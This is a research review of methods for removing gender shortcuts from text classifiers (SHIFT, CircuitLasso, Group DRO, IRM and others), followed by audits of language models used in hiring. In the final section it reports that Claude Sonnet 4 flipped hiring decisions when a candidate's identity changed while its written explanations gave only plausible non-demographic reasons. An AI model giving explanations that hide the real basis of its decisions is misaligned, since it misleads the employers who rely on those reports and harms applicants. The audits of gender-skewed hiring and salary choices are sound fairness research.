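The first two columns also show who benefited. Let $a$ be the average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $c$ the average accuracy on female professors and male nurses. With four groups of equal size,

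$$\text{profession accuracy} = \frac{a+c}{2}, \qquad \text{gender accuracy} = \frac{a+(1-c)}{2}$$

For the original classifier, $a$ is 99.3% and $c$ is 24.5%. SHIFT lowered $a$ to 92.5% and raised $c$ to 84.5%. Retraining the linear classifier on the same skewed biographies then raised $a$ to 95.1% and $c$ to 91.1%. With most of the gender features gone, the classifier had to learn from the descriptions of the work, and its results were close to the oracle's without any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses.

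### Automating the choice of features

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. A program trains a probe to predict gender, ranks the features by their contribution to it and sets the top ones to zero, usually 20. The score is the share of the gap to the oracle that this closes:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

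where each $A$ is a profession accuracy on balanced data. By this formula, the original SHIFT result scores 0.86 before retraining and 1.00 after it.

Automatic scores are far lower. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combines eight autoencoders for Pythia-70M in two ways and compares each combination with a single autoencoder that has as many features as the eight together. In "boosting", each autoencoder learns what the earlier ones failed to reproduce. In "naive bagging", the eight differ only in their random starting weights.

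| Pair of professions | One large autoencoder | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Boosting has the best average for every pair, but it closes less than 7% of the gap. Naive bagging probably does worst because several of its autoencoders learn nearly the same gender feature, so deleting 20 features leaves copies of it in place. The contrast with 0.86 isn't a fair measure of human judgment, because Marks and colleagues deleted 55 features throughout the network, while this test deleted 20 in a single layer. Their autoencoders had also trained on about 20 times as much text.

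The score is also unreliable. Chanin (2026), who helped write the benchmark, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* With 500 features deleted, scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, which would mean that training makes them worse. In artificial data where the true features are known, better autoencoders got lower scores when the test deleted many features. Even at the standard setting of ten features, scores fell for two of four autoencoders. Chanin concludes that nobody should use the score to evaluate autoencoders. Small differences in the score, like those between boosting and the large autoencoder, are therefore weaker evidence, but the original SHIFT result is unaffected because it directly measures a classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

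An autoencoder can help only if it has learned the relevant features. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used five biographies to retrieve similar texts and trained the Pythia autoencoders further on them. Worst-group accuracy after deletion was 88.5% with these autoencoders, compared with 76.0% with the ordinary ones. When the classifier was retrained, the difference shrank to half a point (89.5% against 89.0%).

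The 12.5-point gain may also come partly from how Muhamed and colleagues chose the features. They used balanced, labelled data to select them and tried deleting between 1 and 200. Their figures for the ordinary autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues got when choosing features by human judgment. A more convincing result comes from autoencoders cut to an eighth of their width, where deletion and retraining gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with the ordinary version and 88.5% with the specialised one.

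### Larger models and simpler rivals

SHIFT becomes slow on larger models because it has to estimate the effect of every feature throughout the network. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace this search with a regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts the profession from the features $z$ of one layer and penalises large weights:

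$$\hat{a} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathcal{L}(y,\, a\cdot z) + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The penalty pushes most of the weights close to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and deletes those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, CircuitLasso's search took 107 seconds and SHIFT's took 908. These times exclude the human inspection, which covered 59 features for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT and probably takes longer than either search.

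The table gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
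| Keyword concepts | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Small probe on autoencoder features | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

On Pythia, most of the improvement comes from deleting features. On the Gemma models, profession accuracy stays below 82% until the researchers retrain the classifier. Gender accuracy on these models is already close to 50% after deletion, so the remaining errors may occur because the classifier predicts one profession too often, which retraining can correct.

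The keyword-concept results most weaken the case for the autoencoder methods. They come from concept bottleneck probing, which Marks and colleagues had used as a baseline. Marks and colleagues chose 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and gave the classifier only the similarity between a biography's representation and each word's. This did clearly worse than SHIFT on Pythia, but on Gemma-2-9B it matched the best worst-group accuracy in the table and came within about two points of the best profession accuracy, without an autoencoder or any inspection of features. Yin and colleagues therefore present greater efficiency as their main result and any gain in accuracy as secondary. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler baselines beat autoencoders on several of their benchmark's tasks.

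### What the tests leave open

Professors and nurses are an easy pair because their work shares almost no vocabulary. A classifier that can no longer use gender still has plenty of other evidence, and a person can easily tell a nursing feature from a gender feature. The remaining features might not separate attorneys from paralegals nearly as well, and that pair did worst in Grunenwald and colleagues' reversed test. The studies that had a person choose the features tried only professors and nurses. The harder pairs appear only in the automatic test, where little improved.

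Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even when nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. The procedure doesn't require that knowledge, but they had it, because they built the training set around gender. A fairer test would give the 67 features to people who know only that the task is to tell professors from nurses. Those people might do better than the students who searched highlighted film reviews for planted words, because a feature that responds to "he" may be easy to recognise as irrelevant.

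Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on gender can use an easier method, scrubbing, which deletes words such as pronouns and names from the text. Many of the features in the circuit only detected those words, so scrubbing might achieve much of what SHIFT did. However, training on data this skewed would still strongly favor using the remaining proxies for gender. Marks and colleagues did not include scrubbing among their baselines, so we can't tell from their results how much benefit deleting features adds beyond deleting words.

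## Trials of training methods that discourage shortcuts

A developer can also leave the pronouns in the text and change how the classifier learns, so that relying on them no longer reduces the training error. The methods differ mainly in what the developer must supply.

| Method | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Pronoun-swapped copies | A list of gendered words and their counterparts |
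| Group DRO | A gender label for every training text |
| Deep feature reweighting | A small set of texts balanced by gender within each occupation |
| Just Train Twice | Gender labels for a small validation set, used to choose settings |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Training data split into parts where the shortcut differs in strength |

For biographies, gender labels are cheap because a program can read them off the pronouns. For a shortcut that nobody suspects, they don't exist.

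### Debiased word embeddings

Early attempts changed the word embeddings a classifier starts from. A 2016 procedure by Bolukbasi and colleagues uses pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction, then removes it from words that should be neutral. It keeps the direction in gendered words but makes the two words in each pair identical in every other respect.

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) found that removing the gender component from the embeddings of neutral words made an occupation classifier less fair. On Bias in Bios, the average true positive rate gap rose from 9.1 to 11.9 points. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components had partly masked the signal from the pronouns, so removing them made the pronouns easier for the classifier to use.

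A stronger version removes the gender direction from every word, so "he" and "she" get the same embedding. It reduced the gap to 6.9 points, and accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.7%. Scrubbing gave almost the same gap, 7.0 points, but lowered accuracy to 80.4%. Prost and colleagues attribute the larger drop in accuracy to the way missing words disrupt a sentence.

### Bias from pretraining and bias from the task data

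Changing the embeddings helps only if the pretrained model is a major source of the problem. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tested this by fine-tuning BERT, which means training all of it further, on scrubbed biographies. They added noise to its embeddings beforehand, or skipped pretraining altogether. The gender gaps stayed mostly the same. They also fitted a regression across occupations:

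$$\log\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{she},y}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{he},y}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 u_y + \beta_2 \pi_y$$

Here $u_y$ is the pretrained model's preference for "she" over "he" in sentences about occupation $y$, and $\pi_y$ is the share of women among the training biographies for that occupation. The coefficient $\beta_2$ was larger, which they take as evidence that the task data matter more. But $u_y$ and $\pi_y$ have different units, so the experiments that altered the model are better evidence than comparing their coefficients.

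Baksi and colleagues then changed the task data. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation made no difference to pretrained BERT, but deleting 75 words whose embeddings were close to "he" or "she" reduced the gaps. The first result is surprising because balancing should also weaken the link between occupation and proxies such as "husband". The remaining gaps may reflect differences between men's and women's specialisms, or associations from BERT's pretraining, which would count against the study's main conclusion.

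Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the task data are only part of the explanation. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) tracked language models through the training that turns them into assistants. After this training, the models described people as female more often but kept the base model's occupational stereotypes. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the training texts, too little to explain the shift.

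*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) studied E5, a family of models that turn texts into embeddings. Fine-tuning the base model by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, significantly increased its gender bias on Bias in Bios. The training objective can therefore affect bias too.

### Adding pronoun-swapped copies

Swapped-copy augmentation, also called counterfactual data augmentation, has three steps.

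1. List gendered words with their counterparts, such as "he" and "she".
2. Copy each training text, exchange the listed words and keep the label.
3. Train on the originals and copies together.

The table applies this to the thousand invented biographies. It also shows the effect of giving the four groups equal weight, by multiplying each text's loss by 250 divided by its group's size. The last row is for a hypothetical case in which a fifth of the women in each occupation mention a husband and no men do.

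| | Original | With swapped copies | With equal group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, "he" | 425 | 500 | 250 |
| Surgeon, "she" | 75 | 500 | 250 |
| Nurse, "he" | 50 | 500 | 250 |
| Nurse, "she" | 450 | 500 | 250 |
| Odds ratio for "he" and "surgeon" | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| "Husband", surgeons and nurses | 15 and 90 | 30 and 180 | 50 and 50 |

Both methods remove the pronoun's advantage. In the original data, the net push on the weight of "he" at the start of training was 187.5, compared with 20 for "suture". Equal group weights reduce the push on "he" to zero and leave the push on "suture" at 20, half of which now comes from the six women whose biographies contain the word.

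The last row shows a weakness of swapped copies. Unless "husband" is on the word list, it remains six times as common among nurses as among surgeons. Group weights also balance "husband", because they depend on the person's gender and not on particular words.

Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts had only a modest effect on Bias in Bios in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023). The root mean square gap between men and women fell from 15.7 to 14.2 points, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), swapped copies reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 7.2 points to 0.7. Accuracy for women rose from 91.3% to 95.6%, while accuracy for men fell from 98.6% to 96.3%.

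The same idea works for shortcuts other than gender. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tuned reward models on pairs of answers in which the worse one had an added irrelevant feature, such as jargon. This substantially reduced the models' preference for each of the five features tested.

### Group DRO and deep feature reweighting

Equal group weights can fail in a large network. If the network fits every training text perfectly, all the losses are close to zero, so weighting them has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that equal weighting lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because the network fitted the rarest group too closely at the expense of others.

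Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training texts in group $g$. In the invented biographies, the pronoun rule has a lower average error than the classifier that uses only the described work, but its worst-group error is 100%, while the other classifier's is 15%. A procedure that compared worst-group errors would therefore reject the pronoun rule.

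The algorithm adjusts the group weights $q_g$ as it goes.

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Draw a text from one group and calculate its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network in proportion to the group's new weight, then repeat from step 2.

Training with group DRO also needs to stop before the network fits the training data perfectly. With ordinary settings, its accuracy on the worst MultiNLI group was 66.4%, barely above the 65.7% of standard training. With early stopping, it reached 77.7% on that group, and its average accuracy was about a point lower than with standard training. Early stopping made little difference to standard training, which scored 66.0% on the worst group.

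Deep feature reweighting (DFR) changes much less of the network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko (2022) starts from the idea that standard training already learns the useful features but weights them wrongly.

1. Train the network normally.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Retrain that layer on a small set where the shortcut doesn't hold, such as equal numbers of male and female surgeons and nurses.

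Retraining only the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers discard. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) selected features from every layer and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO usually beat DFR, probably because Group DRO can change the whole network and uses all the training data. But the examples it discusses are images, and DFR did best in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on toxic comments, so the ranking may not hold for text.

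### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replace the group labels with a first model's mistakes.

1. Train a model normally, but stop early.
2. Collect the training texts it misclassifies.
3. Train a new model from the start, counting each of those texts $\lambda$ times.

If the first model learned the pronoun rule, it would misclassify the 75 female surgeons and 50 male nurses. The odds ratio between "he" and "surgeon" in the second round would then be

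$$\frac{425\times 450}{75\lambda\times 50\lambda}=\frac{51}{\lambda^2}$$

With $\lambda = 7$, the ratio is 1.04, so the pronoun is almost useless. With $\lambda = 20$, the ratio is 0.13, and "she" becomes evidence for "surgeon". The method still needs some gender labels because a developer has to find a suitable value of $\lambda$.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the two text collections that Liu and colleagues tested.

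| | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues report that their method closes 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO across MultiNLI, CivilComments and two image collections. It closes about half the gap on MultiNLI and nearly all of it on CivilComments, but simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments.

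Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how researchers choose the training settings. In a task where gender was a shortcut to hair colour in photographs, worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when they chose settings by worst-group accuracy and 40.6% when they chose them by average accuracy. Choosing by worst-group accuracy doesn't require many labels, since 119 labelled validation images were enough to keep worst-group accuracy at 86.9% on photographs of birds.

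Wrong labels also cause problems. If a quarter of the labels in the invented data were flipped at random, the pronoun rule would misclassify about 313 biographies, and 70% of those would be mislabelled. Most of the second model's extra training would then be on wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes another way to do without group labels. A classifier is trained to predict the shortcut attribute, and its predictions are passed to a method such as Group DRO.

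### Fully fine-tuned models on medical biographies

In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) compared several remedies on 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations. They fine-tuned all of RoBERTa. In one experiment, they removed the biographies of all male nurses and psychologists and all female surgeons, dentists and physicians from the training data, then tested on biographies of both men and women.

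The measure of performance is F1, which combines the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly with the share of its labels for that occupation that are correct. The last two columns of the table below come from training on the real data. Gender accuracy is how often a separate classifier correctly predicted gender from the trained network's representations.

| Method | Male nurses, extreme data | Female surgeons, extreme data | Gap between men and women, real data | Gender accuracy, real data |
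|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0 | 14.8 | 2.0 | 93.2% |
| Repeating texts from smaller groups | n/a | n/a | 3.7 | 96.6% |
| Group DRO | 0.0 | 48.5 | 2.2 | 98.2% |
| Spectral decoupling | 0.0 | 38.7 | 1.0 | 96.0% |
| Neutral pronouns, titles and names | 61.5 | 69.1 | 4.2 | 65.4% |

Group DRO couldn't identify any male nurses because the training data contained none, so it had no examples of them to weight more heavily. Only neutralising the gender indicators in both training and test texts worked well, which makes it a better choice than changing the training objective when data is this skewed.

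On the real data, the same method had the largest gap, although it left the least gender information in the network. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores to counter gradient starvation, had the smallest gap. Brandl and colleagues conclude that removing gender information and treating genders equally are different goals. But the differences are small. If the test set has the same mix as the training set, it includes only about 19 male nurses and 24 female surgeons, so the results for one or two people could change the ranking.

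### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a classifier to use evidence that is equally reliable in different parts of the data, called environments, whereas the methods above single out people or words for special treatment. For example, biographies from two countries could serve as environments if "he" were more strongly associated with "surgeon" in one than in the other.

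Grunenwald and colleagues tested the usual practical version, which adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ turns a text into scores, $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ is a number that multiplies all the scores and stays fixed at 1.

1. Calculate the average loss in each environment.
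2. Calculate how quickly that loss would change if all the scores became slightly larger or smaller.
3. Square these slopes, multiply them by $\lambda$ and add them to the losses.
4. Update the classifier to reduce the total, then repeat.

Suppose the pronoun indicates the right occupation 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. The ideal log odds for "he" are 4.60 in the first and 1.39 in the second. Standard training pools the data and settles on 2.14, which corresponds to 89.5%. The slopes are then

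$$2.14\times(0.895-0.99)\approx-0.20 \quad\text{and}\quad 2.14\times(0.895-0.80)\approx 0.20$$

The classifier is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second. Only a pronoun weight of zero makes both slopes zero, so a large $\lambda$ pushes the weight close to zero. A word that is equally reliable in both environments creates no such conflict.

Grunenwald and colleagues first built shortcuts of the three causal origins into three text collections. The table gives accuracy for standard training, then for IRM, after they reversed the shortcut.

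| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes feature | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) did better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data, because it stopped using a clue that still worked there. Even a small difference between environments was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, but it could not detect the shortcut when the environments did not differ.

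In the paper's separate search for a good penalty strength $\lambda$, however, standard training beat IRM on common-cause shortcuts at every value, in all 12 combinations of text collection and label noise. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless write that IRM consistently won. The search averaged over different shortcut strengths, so it isn't directly comparable with the nine settings, but it makes the common-cause results less certain. A common cause is also the most plausible explanation for the link between pronouns and occupations.

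### Ten pairs of professions

Grunenwald and colleagues also used two training environments in the reversed test on pairs of professions from Bias in Bios. The link between gender and profession held for 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other. The results are averages over three runs.

| Pair | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney and paralegal | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Professor and psychologist | 22.5% | 79.6% |
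| Chiropractor and psychologist | 33.9% | 77.4% |
| Chiropractor and nurse | 41.9% | 73.6% |
| Physician and nurse | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| DJ and nurse | 47.1% | 91.7% |
| Rapper and psychologist | 39.8% | 79.4% |
| DJ and paralegal | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Rapper and paralegal | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Rapper and nurse | 52.7% | 87.0% |

IRM raised mean accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. The average gain was 43.9 points for the five pairs with similar biographies, listed first, and 26.9 points for the other five. The similar pairs gained more mostly because they started with more errors. IRM removed 61% of the errors for these pairs and 65% for the others. Accuracy on the pair of attorneys and paralegals remained below the 50% expected from guessing, and the gain for DJs and paralegals was smaller than its variation between runs.

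The gains are large, but the conditions favoured IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the training texts because the vocabulary of each profession would otherwise have left gender with too little influence. They also kept DistilBERT frozen, whereas a fully fine-tuned network might satisfy IRM's penalty while still using the shortcut.

Grunenwald and colleagues also used gender labels to create the two environments. A developer with those labels could apply Group DRO or DFR directly, and they didn't compare IRM with either. IRM would be most useful where environments occur naturally, but the evidence that it works there is weaker. They cite work on MultiNLI by Dranker and colleagues, who found that IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres and more when they were built around a known bias.

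### The price of a stronger penalty

The ActorCorr results show what happens as the penalty grows. To build this collection of film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues planted actors' names in 5% of the reviews. The names matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The last two columns show how many points accuracy fell when a name was misleading.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Accuracy over all test versions | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
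|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A mild penalty reduced reliance on the names and slightly raised accuracy. The average loss was lowest at a penalty of 100, at 4.9 points, but only because the two columns partly cancel out. Positive reviews had become easier to classify with the "negative" actor in them, so the classifier was still responding to the name. Ignoring the signs, the average effect was larger at a penalty of 100 (10 points) than at 75 (6.3 points).

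The best setting also depended on how common the names were. When a quarter of the reviews contained names, a penalty of 50 reduced the average loss from 29.1 to 11.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%.

### Harm to the people a remedy should protect

A remedy can close the gap between two groups without helping either. For example, if a classifier correctly identifies 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, making it miss more of the men would equalise the rates. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose that a remedy must shrink the gap substantially without making results worse for the group that did worse before. A stricter version also protects the other group from worse results.

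Four remedies were tested on Bias in Bios. Equality of opportunity adjusts a classifier's decisions to equalise true positive rates across genders, and decoupling trains a separate classifier for each gender. The other two were adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts and iterative nullspace projection, the repeated erasure described in the previous section.

| Method | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | Root mean square gap |
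|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.6% | 78.7% | 15.7 |
| Equality of opportunity | 73.4% | 71.4% | 12.0 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 80.6% | 78.7% | 15.6 |
| Swapped copies | 80.6% | 78.5% | 14.2 |
| Nullspace projection | 78.9% | 76.8% | 12.1 |

Training for equality of opportunity lowered scores by about seven points for both women and men, which fits Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reducing bias made results worse for both genders. But training with gender-swapped copies lowered scores by only 0.02 points for women and 0.19 for men. These figures are averages, and the effect varied by occupation, with swapped copies widening the gender gap in 39% of occupations.

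No method met the two conditions in more than half of the cases. Some of these failures may be noise, because the conditions allow no decline at all and small random changes would often violate them. Decoupled classifiers passed most often, but they changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the conditions as a minimum that a remedy should meet before anyone considers its benefits.

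In other trials, narrowing the gender gap sometimes lowered performance and sometimes didn't. When Brandl and colleagues balanced their medical biographies by discarding texts, the gap shrank from 2.0 to 0.8 points, but F1 fell from 87.5 to 84.4 for women and from 85.5 to 83.6 for men. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports that Self-Debiasing raised Llama-3.1's accuracy by 3.1 points for women and 4.8 for men, and narrowed the root mean square gap by 2.6 points. Another method, DDP, raised accuracy for both genders but widened that gap by 1.9 points.

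The test of invariant risk minimization (IRM) on pairs of professions included only people whose gender was unusual for their work, so it is still unknown how many male attorneys or female paralegals the IRM-trained classifier gets wrong.

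## Audits of hiring models and the question of unfair use

Some employers now use language models to help decide whom to interview. Researchers audit these models by adapting the correspondence experiment from labour economics. In the original method, economists send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in a detail such as the name, then count the replies. In an audit, researchers give the applications to the model instead.

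An application can reveal gender through the first name or through pronouns stated beside it, as in "Emily Walker (she/her)". Most audits vary only the name, and several change the name and pronouns together, so there is much less evidence on pronouns than on names.

### Choosing between two candidates

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested names and stated pronouns separately. Rozado gave 22 language models 700 job descriptions from 70 professions. Each description came with two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and the model had to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. The models picked the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 usable answers, and every model significantly favoured women.

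Let $p$ be the share of CV pairs where a model picks the woman both times, and $q$ the share where it picks the man both times. In the remaining pairs, it picks the same CV twice, which means one woman and one man. The women's share of all picks is then

$$p + \frac{1-p-q}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

A share of 56.9% means that $p$ exceeds $q$ by 13.8 percentage points. A model that always picked the first CV would score 50%. The models picked the first CV 63.5% of the time, so on average a candidate's place in the prompt mattered more than the name.

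In the pronoun test, Rozado stated the pronouns of only one candidate in each pair, "he/him" for the man or "she/her" for the woman, then repeated the test with only the other candidate's pronouns stated. The models picked the candidate with stated pronouns 53.0% of the time, and 17 of the 22 showed a significant preference for that candidate. The test measures the effect of stating pronouns that the name already suggests, and doesn't compare "she" with "he". It had no control with another harmless note beside the name, so the models may have responded to the extra text rather than the pronouns.

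The preference for women almost disappeared when the models rated each CV alone on a scale from 1 to 10. Women's CVs scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, and the difference wasn't significant for any single model. A forced choice between two nearly equal candidates can turn a slight preference into a decision.

### Interviews and salaries

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked models to say yes or no to one applicant at a time. They used 6,007 real entry-level job postings and compared 48,048 pairs of male and female names per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in men's favour. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and two showed no gap.

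Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models with human values reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024 and didn't compare any model before and after alignment training.

Embedding models, which rank résumés by their similarity to the job description, gave a different result. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that three such models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of statistical comparisons, which is not the share of places that women got. It also found that Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of comparisons, which an average over all men would hide.

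Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés. The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills. They differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Each model estimated salaries in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

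To separate the effect of wording from the effect of gender, the researchers varied the two independently across 300 résumés, so that some men were described as "empathetic" and some women as "decisive". The table shows how much changing each from female to male raised the salary estimate in the ordinary recruiter role.

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
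| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

The descriptive words mattered for every model. In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect (1.99%) only on Llama's estimates.

Keita and colleagues also asked the models for salaries "based on the name only" and "based on name and pronouns given". The models received the whole profile each time, and only the instruction changed. The difference in salaries therefore does not isolate the effect of the pronouns, and the audit gives no separate figure for it.

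### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree partly because they changed different things. GPT-4o-mini gave the male version a higher salary when the descriptive words differed as well as the name, but showed no significant preference for men when the words were the same. An audit that varies both can therefore show a bias towards men in a model that doesn't favour men's names.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. DeepSeek's models favoured women in the interview decisions that Gao and colleagues collected, but a man's name, title and pronouns raised DeepSeek's salary estimates. One possible reason, which nobody has tested directly, is that estimating a salary resembles predicting what people earn, and men earn more on average, while an interview decision more obviously calls for equal treatment.

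A general preference for women can also coexist with occupational stereotypes. The models in Rozado's study favoured women in every profession, though not significantly for carpenters, and the preference was stronger in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48). The wording of job postings may reinforce these stereotypes. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes research by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which postings in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated that emphasis when it evaluated candidates.

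### Realistic prompts and an edit inside the model

A hiring model can appear unbiased in a simple audit but show bias in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used up to 120 résumés of information technology workers and four anti-bias instructions. They changed names and pronouns together, for example from "Todd Baker (He/him)" to "Tamika Williams (She/her)". They then made the audit more realistic by adding the job's locations and a description of Meta's culture from its careers page.

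The table gives the share of women accepted minus the share of men, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the effect of an edit inside the model, which was possible only for the open models.

| Model | Simple prompt | With company details | With company details and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
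| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 4.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 2.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 6.1 | – |

The company text included a passage on diversity, but removing it made little difference. An instruction to accept only the top candidates sometimes widened the gap further. With one of the four instructions, Gemini accepted 49.6% of women and 35.6% of men, even though it had to write out its reasoning first.

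Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender, so an employer reading them would see only plausible remarks about experience or formatting.

The edit is a variant of linear erasure. Karvonen and Marks took the difference between a model's average internal activity on texts about men and on texts about women, and used it to define a direction $u$ of length 1. They then changed each list of numbers $v$ inside the model to

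$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two averages along $u$. If texts about men averaged 2 along this direction and texts about women averaged 6, every text would now get a 4. Simple erasure would set the value to zero, which the Gemma-3 models tolerated badly. They edited a direction for race in the same way, at every layer and every token.

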